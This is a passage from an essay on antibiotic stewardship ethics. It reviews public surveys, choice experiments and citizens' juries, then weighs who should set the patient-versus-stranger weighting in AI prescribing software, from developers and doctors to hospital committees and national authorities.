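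Dao and colleagues interpret these differences using the philosophical idea of an "ideal observer", someone who knows all the relevant facts and considers everyone's interests equally. No real person is like that, but people come closer when they know about resistance and aren't thinking about their own treatment. Since support for society rose under both conditions, Dao and colleagues argue that policy should give more weight to these informed and impartial views.

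Asking people to judge from both positions is a good idea, because the person who sets a weighting has to consider both the patient and the stranger. But the evidence for the conclusion is thin. The questions about antibiotics differed from the general ones in subject as well as information, so the explanation may not have caused the shift. Even when people were most informed and impartial, their average answer was 4.04, almost exactly the middle of the scale. The meaning of the middle is also unclear, since someone who counts everybody equally would favour the patient if the patient has sepsis and society if the patient has a cold.

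Dao and colleagues also suggest that a questionnaire measuring utilitarian attitudes could help develop a way to find impartial people to consult. In their data, people who scored higher on it were more likely to put society first, so choosing participants by score would partly determine the result in advance.

### Choosing between treatments for a sore throat

In a discrete-choice experiment, people choose from a series of options that differ in several features, and researchers use a statistical model to work out from those choices how much each feature mattered. This avoids asking people directly how much they value something. The Liverpool developers used a similar method with prescribers.

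Dorgali, Longo and colleagues ran such an experiment with members of the British public in 2016 (*A General Public Study on Preferences and Welfare Impacts of Antimicrobial Resistance*). Participants imagined having a sore throat, a fever and other symptoms, with a 5%, 10% or 20% chance of a bacterial infection that needed antibiotics. They made nine choices, each time picking one of two antibiotic treatments or deciding not to see a doctor. The options differed in when treatment started, how long recovery took, how likely side effects were and how common resistant infections would be by 2050.

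Of the 2,579 people who completed the choices, 1,151 (about 45%) turned down antibiotics every time. In the same country, 47.4% of Ito and colleagues' respondents wanted the Individual AI for themselves and for strangers. The contrast shows how much people's answers depend on the question. It is easy to refuse an antibiotic for a sore throat that is probably viral, and some of these people may simply have disliked going to the doctor.

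Dorgali and colleagues left this group out of the main analysis because its members never traded one feature against another. They also dropped 57 people who always picked the option in the same position. Among the remaining 1,371, future resistance was the most important feature overall. When the chance of bacterial infection was 20% rather than 5%, resistance mattered less and a quick recovery mattered more, as the threshold formula would suggest.

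These choices still can't be used to set a weighting for one course of antibiotics. The option of not seeing a doctor came with a 5% rate of resistant infections by 2050, while the antibiotic options came with 20%, 50% or 80%. Treating one person's sore throat can't change the rate that much. Participants were in effect judging what would happen if everyone did the same, so their answers are better evidence about a national policy than about the marginal harm of a prescription. The results also exclude the people who were least willing to take antibiotics.

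The researchers asked about money separately from the treatment choices, because most British people expect health care to be free and a price would have made those choices unrealistic. On average, households would pay £87 a year in extra tax for five years to make better use of antibiotics in health care. Across 19.2 million households, that is about £1.7 billion a year, or £8.35 billion over the five years (the paper's summary wrongly gives the larger figure as annual). People willing to pay this tax might still want an antibiotic when ill.

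### What happens when people have time to discuss it

A citizens' jury is a small group who hear from experts over several days, question them and reach a verdict. For *Assessing the public acceptability of proposed policy interventions* (2017), Degeling, Johnson and colleagues held two juries in Australia, one in Western Sydney and one in the rural town of Dubbo. The 29 jurors ranked ways to reduce the misuse of antibiotics, including some they had proposed.

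Both juries wanted tighter control of prescribers. They supported monitoring doctors' antibiotic use and requiring a written justification in the patient's record for every prescription. They rejected higher prices outright because these would hurt people who needed treatment. They also gave a low priority to making patients wait at least three days before a pharmacy could dispense the drug. Degeling and colleagues conclude that jurors were very reluctant to move the risks and burdens of stewardship onto patients.

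*A Citizens' Jury on Antimicrobial Stewardship* (Longley, Thomas and O'Neill, 2016) reports that a 14-member Welsh jury wanted doctors to use deferred prescriptions much more widely. The jury was considering back-up prescriptions for suitable patients, with safeguards. Its view does not necessarily contradict the Australian result, because the proposal there was to ban same-day dispensing. The woman with urinary symptoms might accept the Welsh version and resent the Australian one, though both would make her wait.

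The Australian jurors discussed antibiotics that people don't need, which is the easier problem. Nobody asked them whether a doctor should withhold a drug that would probably help a patient. A later jury in Liverpool, which Pfizer partly funded, dealt with sharing patients' data to track resistance (Bozentko and Atwood, 2022, *Liverpool Antimicrobial Resistance (AMR) Citizens’ Jury*).

Verdicts alone can't show whether discussion changed anyone's mind, because the jurors might have thought the same at the start. For *Understanding what citizens think about Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026), Mendelson, Siu and colleagues surveyed 2,419 people in Brazil, Colombia, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Tanzania before and after a deliberative poll. They randomly assigned 1,280 of them to about ten hours of reading, online discussion and questions to experts. The other 1,139 only answered the surveys.

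Among participants in the discussions, average support rose for 43 of 45 policy proposals. The comparison with the control groups is much less clear. In Brazil and Colombia, participants and controls did not differ significantly on any proposal after correction for the large number of tests. Participants in Nigeria supported most proposals more than the control group did, but in Tanzania and Indonesia the published averages are higher in the control group for many proposals. Mendelson and colleagues point out that support was often so high at the start that it had little room to rise.

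Discussion sometimes made people less restrictive. In Tanzania, support for letting pharmacists dispense some basic antibiotics without a prescription rose from 41.3% to 72.5%, while Brazilians became more opposed. Tanzanians may have been thinking of people who can't easily see a doctor. None of the 45 proposals dealt with whether one patient should go without a useful antibiotic for the sake of others, so the poll is limited evidence of how people would set a weighting after careful thought.

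### Acceptance, a range of values or a mandate

People can accept a policy they wouldn't have chosen. Someone who prefers the Individual AI might still be content with a clinic that asks her to wait two days and phones with the result. To find out, researchers would have to ask people whether they would use such a clinic, or track whether its patients go elsewhere for antibiotics. The juries provide some evidence that informed people will accept strict rules for doctors more readily than burdens on patients, though 43 jurors in Australia and Wales can't show how common that view is.

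Surveys could also estimate a range of weightings by asking people to trade their own discomfort against a stranger's. For example, a survey could ask whether someone would accept one more day of burning to spare a stranger two days of it, and then whether they would do so to spare the stranger one day. A person who agrees to the first exchange but refuses the second has a weighting between 0.5 and 1. Since people answer differently when they imagine being the patient, the survey should also ask what they would want if they were the stranger.

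Suppose most answers fell between 0.5 and 1. With the invented figures for mild illness, the treatment threshold would be between 10% and 15%. The woman with a 12% chance of infection would get an antibiotic at a 10% threshold but wait at 15%, so the survey wouldn't settle her case. It would still give a developer a good reason not to use a weighting of 5, which would put the threshold at 55%.

None of these studies gives anyone the authority to impose a particular weighting on people who disagree. The respondents weren't voting on a real policy and had no reason to think their answers would bind anyone. Even a real vote would leave open whether a majority should decide this, especially since many of the people resistance will harm are too young to vote or not yet born.

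## Who should set the weighting

Before the woman's clinic can use its software, someone has to choose the weighting. With the invented figures for mild illness, she gets an antibiotic today if the weighting is below 0.7 and has to wait if it is above. This could be chosen by the software's developers, her doctor, doctors as a group, the woman herself, the clinic or hospital, a national health authority, or members of the public who have studied the question.

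### Predicting outcomes and choosing between people

Doctors and microbiologists know much more than other people about how likely an infection is, how well a drug works and how resistance spreads, which helps them estimate *p*, *B*, *c* and *E* in the threshold formula. But they can't use that knowledge to work out how much a stranger's illness should count against the patient's. Their expertise doesn't give them the right to set that weight, just as being able to predict which of two villages a dam would flood doesn't give an engineer the right to choose between them.

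In *Who decides who goes first?*, Battisti and Mannelli (2025) make a similar distinction for intensive care beds and other scarce treatment. They argue that science can in principle settle disagreements about facts, but that there is no comparable method for disagreements about values. They also distinguish choosing a rule from applying it. A doctor who has examined a patient is the best person to judge whether the patient counts as severely ill, but the examination doesn't show how much severe illness should matter.

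In practice, whoever estimates *E* has to decide how a death in 20 years compares with a death today, so specialists who think they are supplying only facts may be supplying part of the weighting. Talk of "optimising" antibiotic use can also hide the need for such judgements. Olivia Kates, an infectious disease researcher and bioethicist, points out in *Antimicrobial Stewardship* (AMA Journal of Ethics, 2024) that nobody can maximise the benefits of treatment and minimise resistance together without first agreeing how to weigh them.

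### Developers

There are practical reasons for developers to set the weighting. The software needs a number, developers understand how that number interacts with the rest of the score, and with a single setting, similar patients would get the same advice everywhere. TREAT's developers set its ecological costs themselves.

Patients and citizens didn't choose the AI's developers and can't replace them. A company also has commercial reasons to prefer one weighting to another, and the people who will catch resistant bacteria aren't its customers. It may give resistance a low weight because hospitals complain about undertreated patients, or a high one because health services want software that helps them meet targets for antibiotic use.

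*From General Principles to Procedural Values* (Nyrup, 2021) suggests that technology companies could settle such trade-offs through committees that give public reasons for their decisions and hear challenges to them, and that the law could require this. A committee would be better than one programmer's guess, but the company could still fill it with people who share its views unless the law also specified who sits on it.

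### The treating doctor

The treating doctor knows the patient and has to face her if something goes wrong. The doctor may also know that the patient lives with someone who has a weak immune system, which makes spreading resistant bacteria at home more dangerous than average. *Thinking Beyond the "Core" Antibiotic Stewardship Interventions* (2021) argues that American hospitals have wrongly made stewardship teams responsible for appropriate antibiotic use, when that responsibility belongs with the clinicians who prescribe. That is a good reason to hold doctors to a standard, but it doesn't mean each doctor should set it.

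If treating doctors set the weighting, two of them could treat the same patient differently because of values neither had stated. Battisti and Mannelli reject giving doctors this role mainly for this reason, and add that emotion and bias can influence decisions at the bedside. Lambregts, Rump and colleagues (2021), in *Antimicrobial guidelines in clinical practice*, call it "untenable" to expect doctors to balance present against future patients during individual consultations.

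In a case in the AMA Journal of Ethics, a doctor orders meropenem for a confused 89-year-old who might have a urinary infection. A pharmacist points out that the urine test looks normal and that a narrower drug covers the likely bacteria. The doctor refuses to change the order because a bad outcome would be the doctor's "professional responsibility", and gives way only when the physician in charge of antibiotic stewardship calls. Concern about blame seems to have influenced this doctor at least as much as any view about how to weigh the patient's benefit against the harm of resistance to others.

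### What doctors trade when they prescribe

Choice experiments can measure what doctors weigh. In one that ran from June 2018 to January 2019, 100 hospital prescribers in the UK imagined reviewing patients who had started antibiotics three days earlier. Each decided whether to continue or stop treatment in 15 cases, which varied in the patient's symptoms and previous health, the risks of continuing and of stopping, local guidelines, and pressure from other people.

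They continued treatment in 69% of the cases. A one-percentage-point increase in the risk of harm from stopping made them 2.6 points more likely to continue, while the same increase in the risk from continuing made them only 1.3 points less likely to continue. They therefore counted a risk from continuing about half as heavily as an equal risk from stopping. The risks of continuing can include side effects as well as resistance, so this ratio doesn't show how they weighed the patient against strangers.

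Some of the other influences had little to do with anyone's health. Prescribers were 19 points more likely to continue if stopping strongly conflicted with local guidelines. They were also 10 points more likely to continue under heavy outside pressure than under none, although they had ranked pressure as the least important of the six factors. A developer who derived a weighting from such choices could mistake deference to colleagues for a value and build it into the software.

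The prescribers also differed from one another. Two continued treatment in all 15 cases, while the most restrained continued in only three. Consultants, the most senior doctors, were more willing to stop.

*Physician Antibiotic Prescribing Preferences in Community Acquired Pneumonia* (Hong, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger American experiment, in which 756 physicians chose between pairs of hypothetical antibiotics for pneumonia or complicated urinary infections. The speed of symptom improvement accounted for 28% of the influence on their choices, and dosing frequency for 27%. Hospital doctors cared most about speed, while doctors outside hospital cared most about convenient dosing.

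The risk of future resistance mattered least, at 7% to 13% depending on the illness and setting. But the question was about resistance in the same patient, so even a doctor who cared only about that patient had a reason to avoid it. The percentages also depend on how much the invented drugs differed, and resistance would probably have counted for more if the drugs' resistance risks had been further apart.

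Both experiments can help developers predict which advice doctors will resist, but they are weak grounds for letting doctors' habits determine the weighting. Neither addressed how much harm to a stranger should count, and the American doctors seem to have given little weight even to antibiotic resistance that would harm their own patient.

### Doctors and pharmacists as a group

A group can even out the quirks of its members and publish what it decides. Battisti and Mannelli give the example of Italian intensive care doctors, whose professional society published criteria early in the COVID-19 pandemic for allocating beds. People could at least read the rules that might apply to them. But Battisti and Mannelli think doctors alone usually lack the ethical, legal and economic expertise to justify such rules fully.

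The 49 prescribers who ranked drugs for the Liverpool algorithm never discussed their answers, so they were a group only in a statistical sense. A Delphi process goes further, because experts answer questions separately, see the results, and then go through further rounds of answers or discussion until enough of them agree.

The UK has already used this method to decide which antibiotics doctors should hold back. *Adaptation of the WHO AWaRe (Access, Watch, Reserve) antibiotic classification*, by Bou-Antoun, Oettle and colleagues, describes a survey in which 61 experts from the four UK nations sorted antibiotics into the AWaRe categories. A drug's category was settled if at least 70% agreed. Seventeen experts then discussed the 28 unresolved drugs in two workshops, voting anonymously before and after the discussion. A government advisory committee endorsed the result.

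The new list differs from the WHO's on 17 of 90 antibiotics. Most importantly, it moves amoxicillin with clavulanic acid, which English hospitals use heavily, from Access to Watch. Access drugs made up 69.7% of antibiotic use in England in 2022 on the WHO's list, but 63.7% on the UK list. The UK's target is 70% by 2029, so the experts' decision turned a target that England had almost met into one that requires a real change in prescribing. If software gives a bonus to Access drugs and uses the UK list, their decision also changes what it recommends to individual patients.

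The method was careful, and Bou-Antoun and colleagues explain it in detail. Anonymous voting made it harder for a senior colleague to influence the others. But 48% of those surveyed were pharmacists, 27% were microbiologists and 14% were hospital doctors, and the organisers recruited them through professional networks. They are well placed to judge which drugs promote resistance or *C. difficile*. The organisers didn't ask them how much extra risk a patient should accept to keep a drug in reserve, and 70% agreement among experts wouldn't have settled that question.

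### The patient

The woman has the strongest claim to decide how much her own discomfort and risk matter, and software could follow McDougall's proposal that far. It should stop there because, as Nyrup argues in general terms, consent can settle a trade-off within one person's values but not one between different people. *Can clinical ethics committees be legitimate actors in bedside rationing?* similarly holds that agreement between doctor and patient isn't enough to legitimize a decision that uses scarce resources other people need.

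Patients as a group can help a committee set the weighting. Someone who has had both repeated urinary infections and a resistant one has experienced both sides of the trade-off, and can tell the committee things that a microbiologist can't.

### A hospital committee

Hospitals already weigh patients' benefit against resistance when they choose which antibiotic to give before test results arrive. The Dutch committee did this when it considered switching everyone with suspected sepsis to a carbapenem. Lambregts and colleagues developed a method for such committees. They had noted that there is no agreed level of resistance above which doctors should switch to a broader drug, and that guidelines rarely include the ethical reasons for their recommendations.

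Their method has three phases:

1. The committee gathers facts about the illness, the drugs' side effects, the effect on resistance, and how many people must take the broader drug for one more to benefit. It also asks whether only high-risk patients could get the broader drug.
2. It weighs those facts for the individual patient, then for all patients who would get the drug, then for present and future society.
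3. It checks whether the policy is workable, and writes down which arguments decided the matter. If one of them stops being true, the committee reconsiders.

A panel that included doctors, a pharmacist and two ethicists compared a draft with 24 dilemmas from Dutch hospitals, care homes, general practices and public health services. Two groups then tried it, one on the sepsis case and one on preventing infections after joint surgery. Both groups included a patient and a healthy citizen alongside the professionals.

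All the participants, including the patients and citizens, agreed that doctors can and should restrict patients' choice of early antibiotic treatment to protect future patients. How much risk they would accept depended on how severe the illness was. This is some of the most direct evidence that informed laypeople might accept the trade-off. However, it comes from two small groups in a country with a long tradition of restraint in using antibiotics, and a few laypeople may find it hard to object in a room of professionals.

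The sessions also show how easily a wrong number can affect a moral discussion. In quotations that Lambregts published, one participant found it "unacceptable" to cause resistance in 800 patients in order to treat 80 more adequately. Another cited data that 1,000 carbapenem courses would leave 14 patients carrying resistant bacteria. It takes about 170 courses to cover one extra patient, so treating 80 more would take about 13,600 courses and, at the rate the second participant cited, produce about 190 carriers. That is two or three carriers for each extra patient helped, which someone who rejects ten might accept.

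The method makes a committee state its reasons but doesn't produce a weighting, so two committees could follow it properly and reach opposite decisions. Lambregts and colleagues intend this, but they also say that someone will eventually have to define acceptable levels of risk. They admit that involving everyone takes time, which local antibiotic committees often lack, but they suggest that a small committee could still use the method if it states whose views were missing.

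### A national authority

A national body can draw on more expertise than a hospital, and its decision can apply to everyone. Norway took this approach with its hospital antibiotic guidelines, which the Directorate of Health published in 2013. Feiring and Walter (2017), in *Antimicrobial stewardship*, studied the documents and interviewed eight doctors, five of whom had been closely involved with the guidelines.

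The doctors thought the process was fair, mainly because so many specialties took part. Several compared it to *dugnad*, the Norwegian custom of unpaid communal work. More than 80 health professionals but only two patient representatives contributed, and outsiders had little more than a month to comment on the draft. The doctors were judging guidelines meant for doctors, and patients might have judged them differently.

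The guidelines did include a weighting of sorts, since whether a recommendation was strong or conditional depended partly on the balance between patients' needs and the risk that resistance poses to society. But the interviews didn't cover how the guideline writers struck that balance, and Feiring and Walter recommend studying it. They also mention a heated dispute in the Norwegian medical association's journal about the recommended treatment for sepsis. The dispute led to a formal review of the evidence, which can show how often the drugs fail but not how many failures are acceptable.

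The philosophers Battisti and Mannelli would give the final decision to an elected politician or someone appointed by elected politicians. Experts would advise on the evidence, the law and the arguments, but would not vote. Battisti and Mannelli argue that citizens are entitled to a say in collective decisions that affect them, and that voting for representatives is the most practical way to give them one on such a technical subject. They also argue that governments already choose between values when they decide how much to spend on health and how much on schools, so it would be inconsistent to leave a choice between patients to experts.

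They consider two objections to letting politicians set the weighting. The first is that politicians may not understand the medicine, but they can understand the values at stake if experts explain the rest. The second is that politicians may make terrible decisions, but the constitution, anti-discrimination law and the expert advisers limit what they can do, and democratic institutions can revise a bad choice.

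For antibiotics, a more serious third objection is that many of the people resistance will harm can't vote yet, and some live in other countries. A death from untreated sepsis can become a news story before an election, but nobody can identify a patient who was saved by restraint in prescribing. A politician could therefore follow the rules, listen to the experts and still give resistance too little weight. Experts would feel this pressure too, but they don't have to win an election.

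### Citizens who have time to study the question

Surveys capture first reactions, while a jury or deliberative panel can hear from people who have had sepsis and people who have had resistant infections. Its members don't have patients to defend or a product to sell. They could also decide how much risk a patient should bear to protect strangers, a question the Australian and Welsh juries were never asked.

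A few dozen citizens can't speak for a country, though, and nobody can vote them out if they choose badly. The Dutch sessions suggest that they also depend on whoever selects the experts and checks the figures. These are reasons for a panel to advise a public body that must reply in public, rather than make the final decision itself. Majority opinion shouldn't be decisive on its own either. Nyrup argues that collective decisions should respond to minorities with good reasons to object. For antibiotics, these might include people with cystic fibrosis, who need the drugs often and would also suffer badly from resistance.

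### Accountability for reasonableness

People who can't agree on a weighting may still agree on a fair way to choose one. Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed conditions for rationing when people disagree in this way, and Oczkowski applied them to intensive care. Daniels and Sabin (2008) returned to the conditions in *Accountability for reasonableness* after more than a decade of debate. They call for public reasons, relevant reasons, a way to appeal or revise the decision, and enforcement.

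A decision that meets the four conditions is legitimate, but it may still be wrong. Nyrup compares this to a fair trial, whose verdict people can accept even if they think the jury made a mistake. The woman might accept a weighting of 1 as properly chosen while believing 0.5 would have been better.

Publicity requires publishing the weights and the reasons for them. A developer who fits weights to prescribers' choices can publish the weights, the data and the statistical method, and still be unable to explain why an Access drug deserves its bonus. The prescribers may have had reasons, but the method doesn't record them. A public body that adopted those weights would have to give its own reasons for them.

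The relevance condition would exclude "Our customers complain less at this setting", because fair-minded people couldn't accept it as a reason. It would allow "A stranger's illness matters as much as the patient's", which they could accept as a reason even if they disagreed with it. But there is a good case for 0.5 and for 1, and the condition doesn't settle which to use. *The ethical canary* reports this criticism, that what counts as relevant is too indeterminate, and adds that people also disagree about what makes a procedure fair. Battisti and Mannelli cite critics, including Friedman (2008) in *Beyond Accountability for Reasonableness*, on the difficulty of deciding which reasons count. They reply with a minimum standard that reasons must be impartial, logically sound, based on stated assumptions and consistent with the evidence. That standard rules out a careless weighting but leaves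 the final choice to a vote or to whoever has the authority.

Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, argues that the framework gives cost-effectiveness calculations so much room that it can sacrifice individuals for the sake of groups, and that it leaves conflicts between values to intuition. A committee could give public and relevant reasons for denying a septic patient the best antibiotic, on the grounds that many small benefits to others add up to more. A fixed ceiling on the risk that any patient bears for others would answer much of the first objection, but the committee would have to adopt it as a principle, because the four conditions don't require one.

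Appeals need a fast route and a slower one. The woman needs an answer today, which only her doctor or another clinician can give her. A patient group that thinks the weighting is too high needs a body that will consider the evidence and reply within months. Both routes favour people who know they have been affected, so appeals will mostly push the weighting down. The public body could correct for this by appointing someone to argue for the people resistance will harm.

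Revision also needs a trigger. One participant in the Dutch sepsis session asked when the committee would reconsider, since resistance might rise from 8.8% to 20% or 30% in ten years. Software could flag such a rise automatically, but a change in resistance requires new estimates of *p* and *E*, not necessarily a new weighting.

Enforcement is easiest when a public body makes the decision. The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advised the health service in England on which treatments to fund, aspired to meet the four conditions, according to Schlander (2008). Syrett compares the conditions with the standards of fairness that courts have applied to bodies like NICE. *Does accountability for reasonableness work?* sets out a plan to use an audit tool to check local health commissioners in England against the conditions. An auditor could check a company's weighting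 in the same way, but only if a law or a hospital's contract gave the auditor access. Even a perfect score would show only that the company had followed a fair procedure.

Nyrup mentions two conditions that others have proposed adding: everyone affected should have a say, and the organisers should help those with less knowledge or power to use it. Norway's guideline process, which included two patient representatives and more than 80 professionals, would probably have met neither.

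### Local bacteria and local values

Differences in local resistance are mostly a reason for hospitals to use local data, though they are also the usual argument for letting hospitals set the weighting. Lambregts and colleagues think their method could help hospitals adapt national guidelines to these differences, but most of that adaptation doesn't require a different weighting. Suppose two hospitals both switch to a broad drug when the narrow one has more than a 10% chance of failing. If similar patients have a 6% chance of failure in one hospital and 14% in the other, they will get different drugs under the same weighting.

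Using local values to set the weighting needs a separate justification. A community might discuss the question and decide to accept more risk to future patients than its neighbours do. Lambregts and colleagues expect attitudes to uncertainty and to future patients to differ around the world, and didn't design their method to produce uniform decisions. Different weightings are harder to justify within one health service. If one clinic uses a weighting of 0.5 and another across town uses 1, the woman gets an antibiotic at the first and waits at the second. That breaks the principle of treating like cases alike, which Battisti and Mannelli regard as a minimum requirement of fairness.

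A hospital also has a reason to undercount the harm. Suppose 40% of the harm from resistance falls on people who will be treated elsewhere, and the hospital counts only its own patients. Its estimate of *E* drops from 1 to 0.6, and the threshold at a weighting of 1 drops from 15% to 11%. The woman now gets the antibiotic, even though nobody has decided to give less weight to people treated elsewhere.

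Countries can make the same mistake, because resistant bacteria travel with patients, tourists and food. The AWaRe list, which the WHO encourages countries to adapt, is the closest thing to a shared international standard, but no comparable list exists for weightings. Bou-Antoun and colleagues recommend using the UK version of AWaRe for stewardship at home and the WHO version for comparisons with other countries, which at least lets outsiders see where the two differ.

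### Dividing the decision

Several parties could share the work of setting the weighting. A public body would set a permitted range, hospitals would choose a weighting within it, clinicians could depart from the AI's advice if they gave their reasons, and someone would publish the results. None of these writers proposes the whole arrangement, but most of its parts have support.

Battisti and Mannelli's argument supports having someone with a democratic mandate set the weighting, and a citizens' panel could advise. But a range for the weighting achieves little if hospitals or developers can choose their own estimate of *E*. With a permitted range of 0.5 to 1, a hospital that doubled *E* could raise its threshold for mild illness to 25% without breaking the rule. The public body should therefore express the range as treatment thresholds for standard cases, such as 10% to 15% for mild urinary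 symptoms in an otherwise healthy adult.

The body would also have to admit how little anyone knows about *E*. Two published prices for one course differ by a factor of 14, so no calculation can justify a range as narrow as 10% to 15%. The body would be making a policy decision under uncertainty, and it should say so and set a date to review the decision. If it presented the range as a scientific finding, the first better estimate of *E* could discredit the whole arrangement.

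Lambregts and colleagues support local policy-making and think their method would make it easier to compare hospitals. Local staff may also trust a weighting more if they helped to choose it. But letting hospitals choose is the weakest part of the arrangement. They would be pushed towards the bottom of the range because they fear complaints and because harm from resistance also falls on other hospitals' patients. The bottom of the range would then become the national weighting in practice. Combining one national weighting with local data on resistance would treat similar patients more alike and lose little.

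Battisti and Mannelli accept that no rule can cover every patient and that doctors must keep some discretion, but they want to minimise it. If doctors recorded why they overrode the software, the public body could learn from their reasons. This part of the arrangement fails if nearly all the overrides go one way. In the earlier example, one-sided overrides lowered the effective weighting from 1 to 0.4, below the bottom of the permitted range, even though the software was set at the top.

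England already publishes each hospital's use of Access, Watch and Reserve antibiotics online, so hospitals can compare themselves with their peers. Bou-Antoun and colleagues acknowledge that the figures don't adjust for age, sex or deprivation. A hospital could therefore look wasteful only because its patients are older and sicker.

The website that reports antibiotic use should also show how many patients became seriously ill after following the software's advice to wait, because a hospital can lower its antibiotic use by leaving infections untreated. Somebody would have to follow those patients up. The woman who developed sepsis went to a hospital, and her clinic's figures would include her only if the hospital told the clinic.
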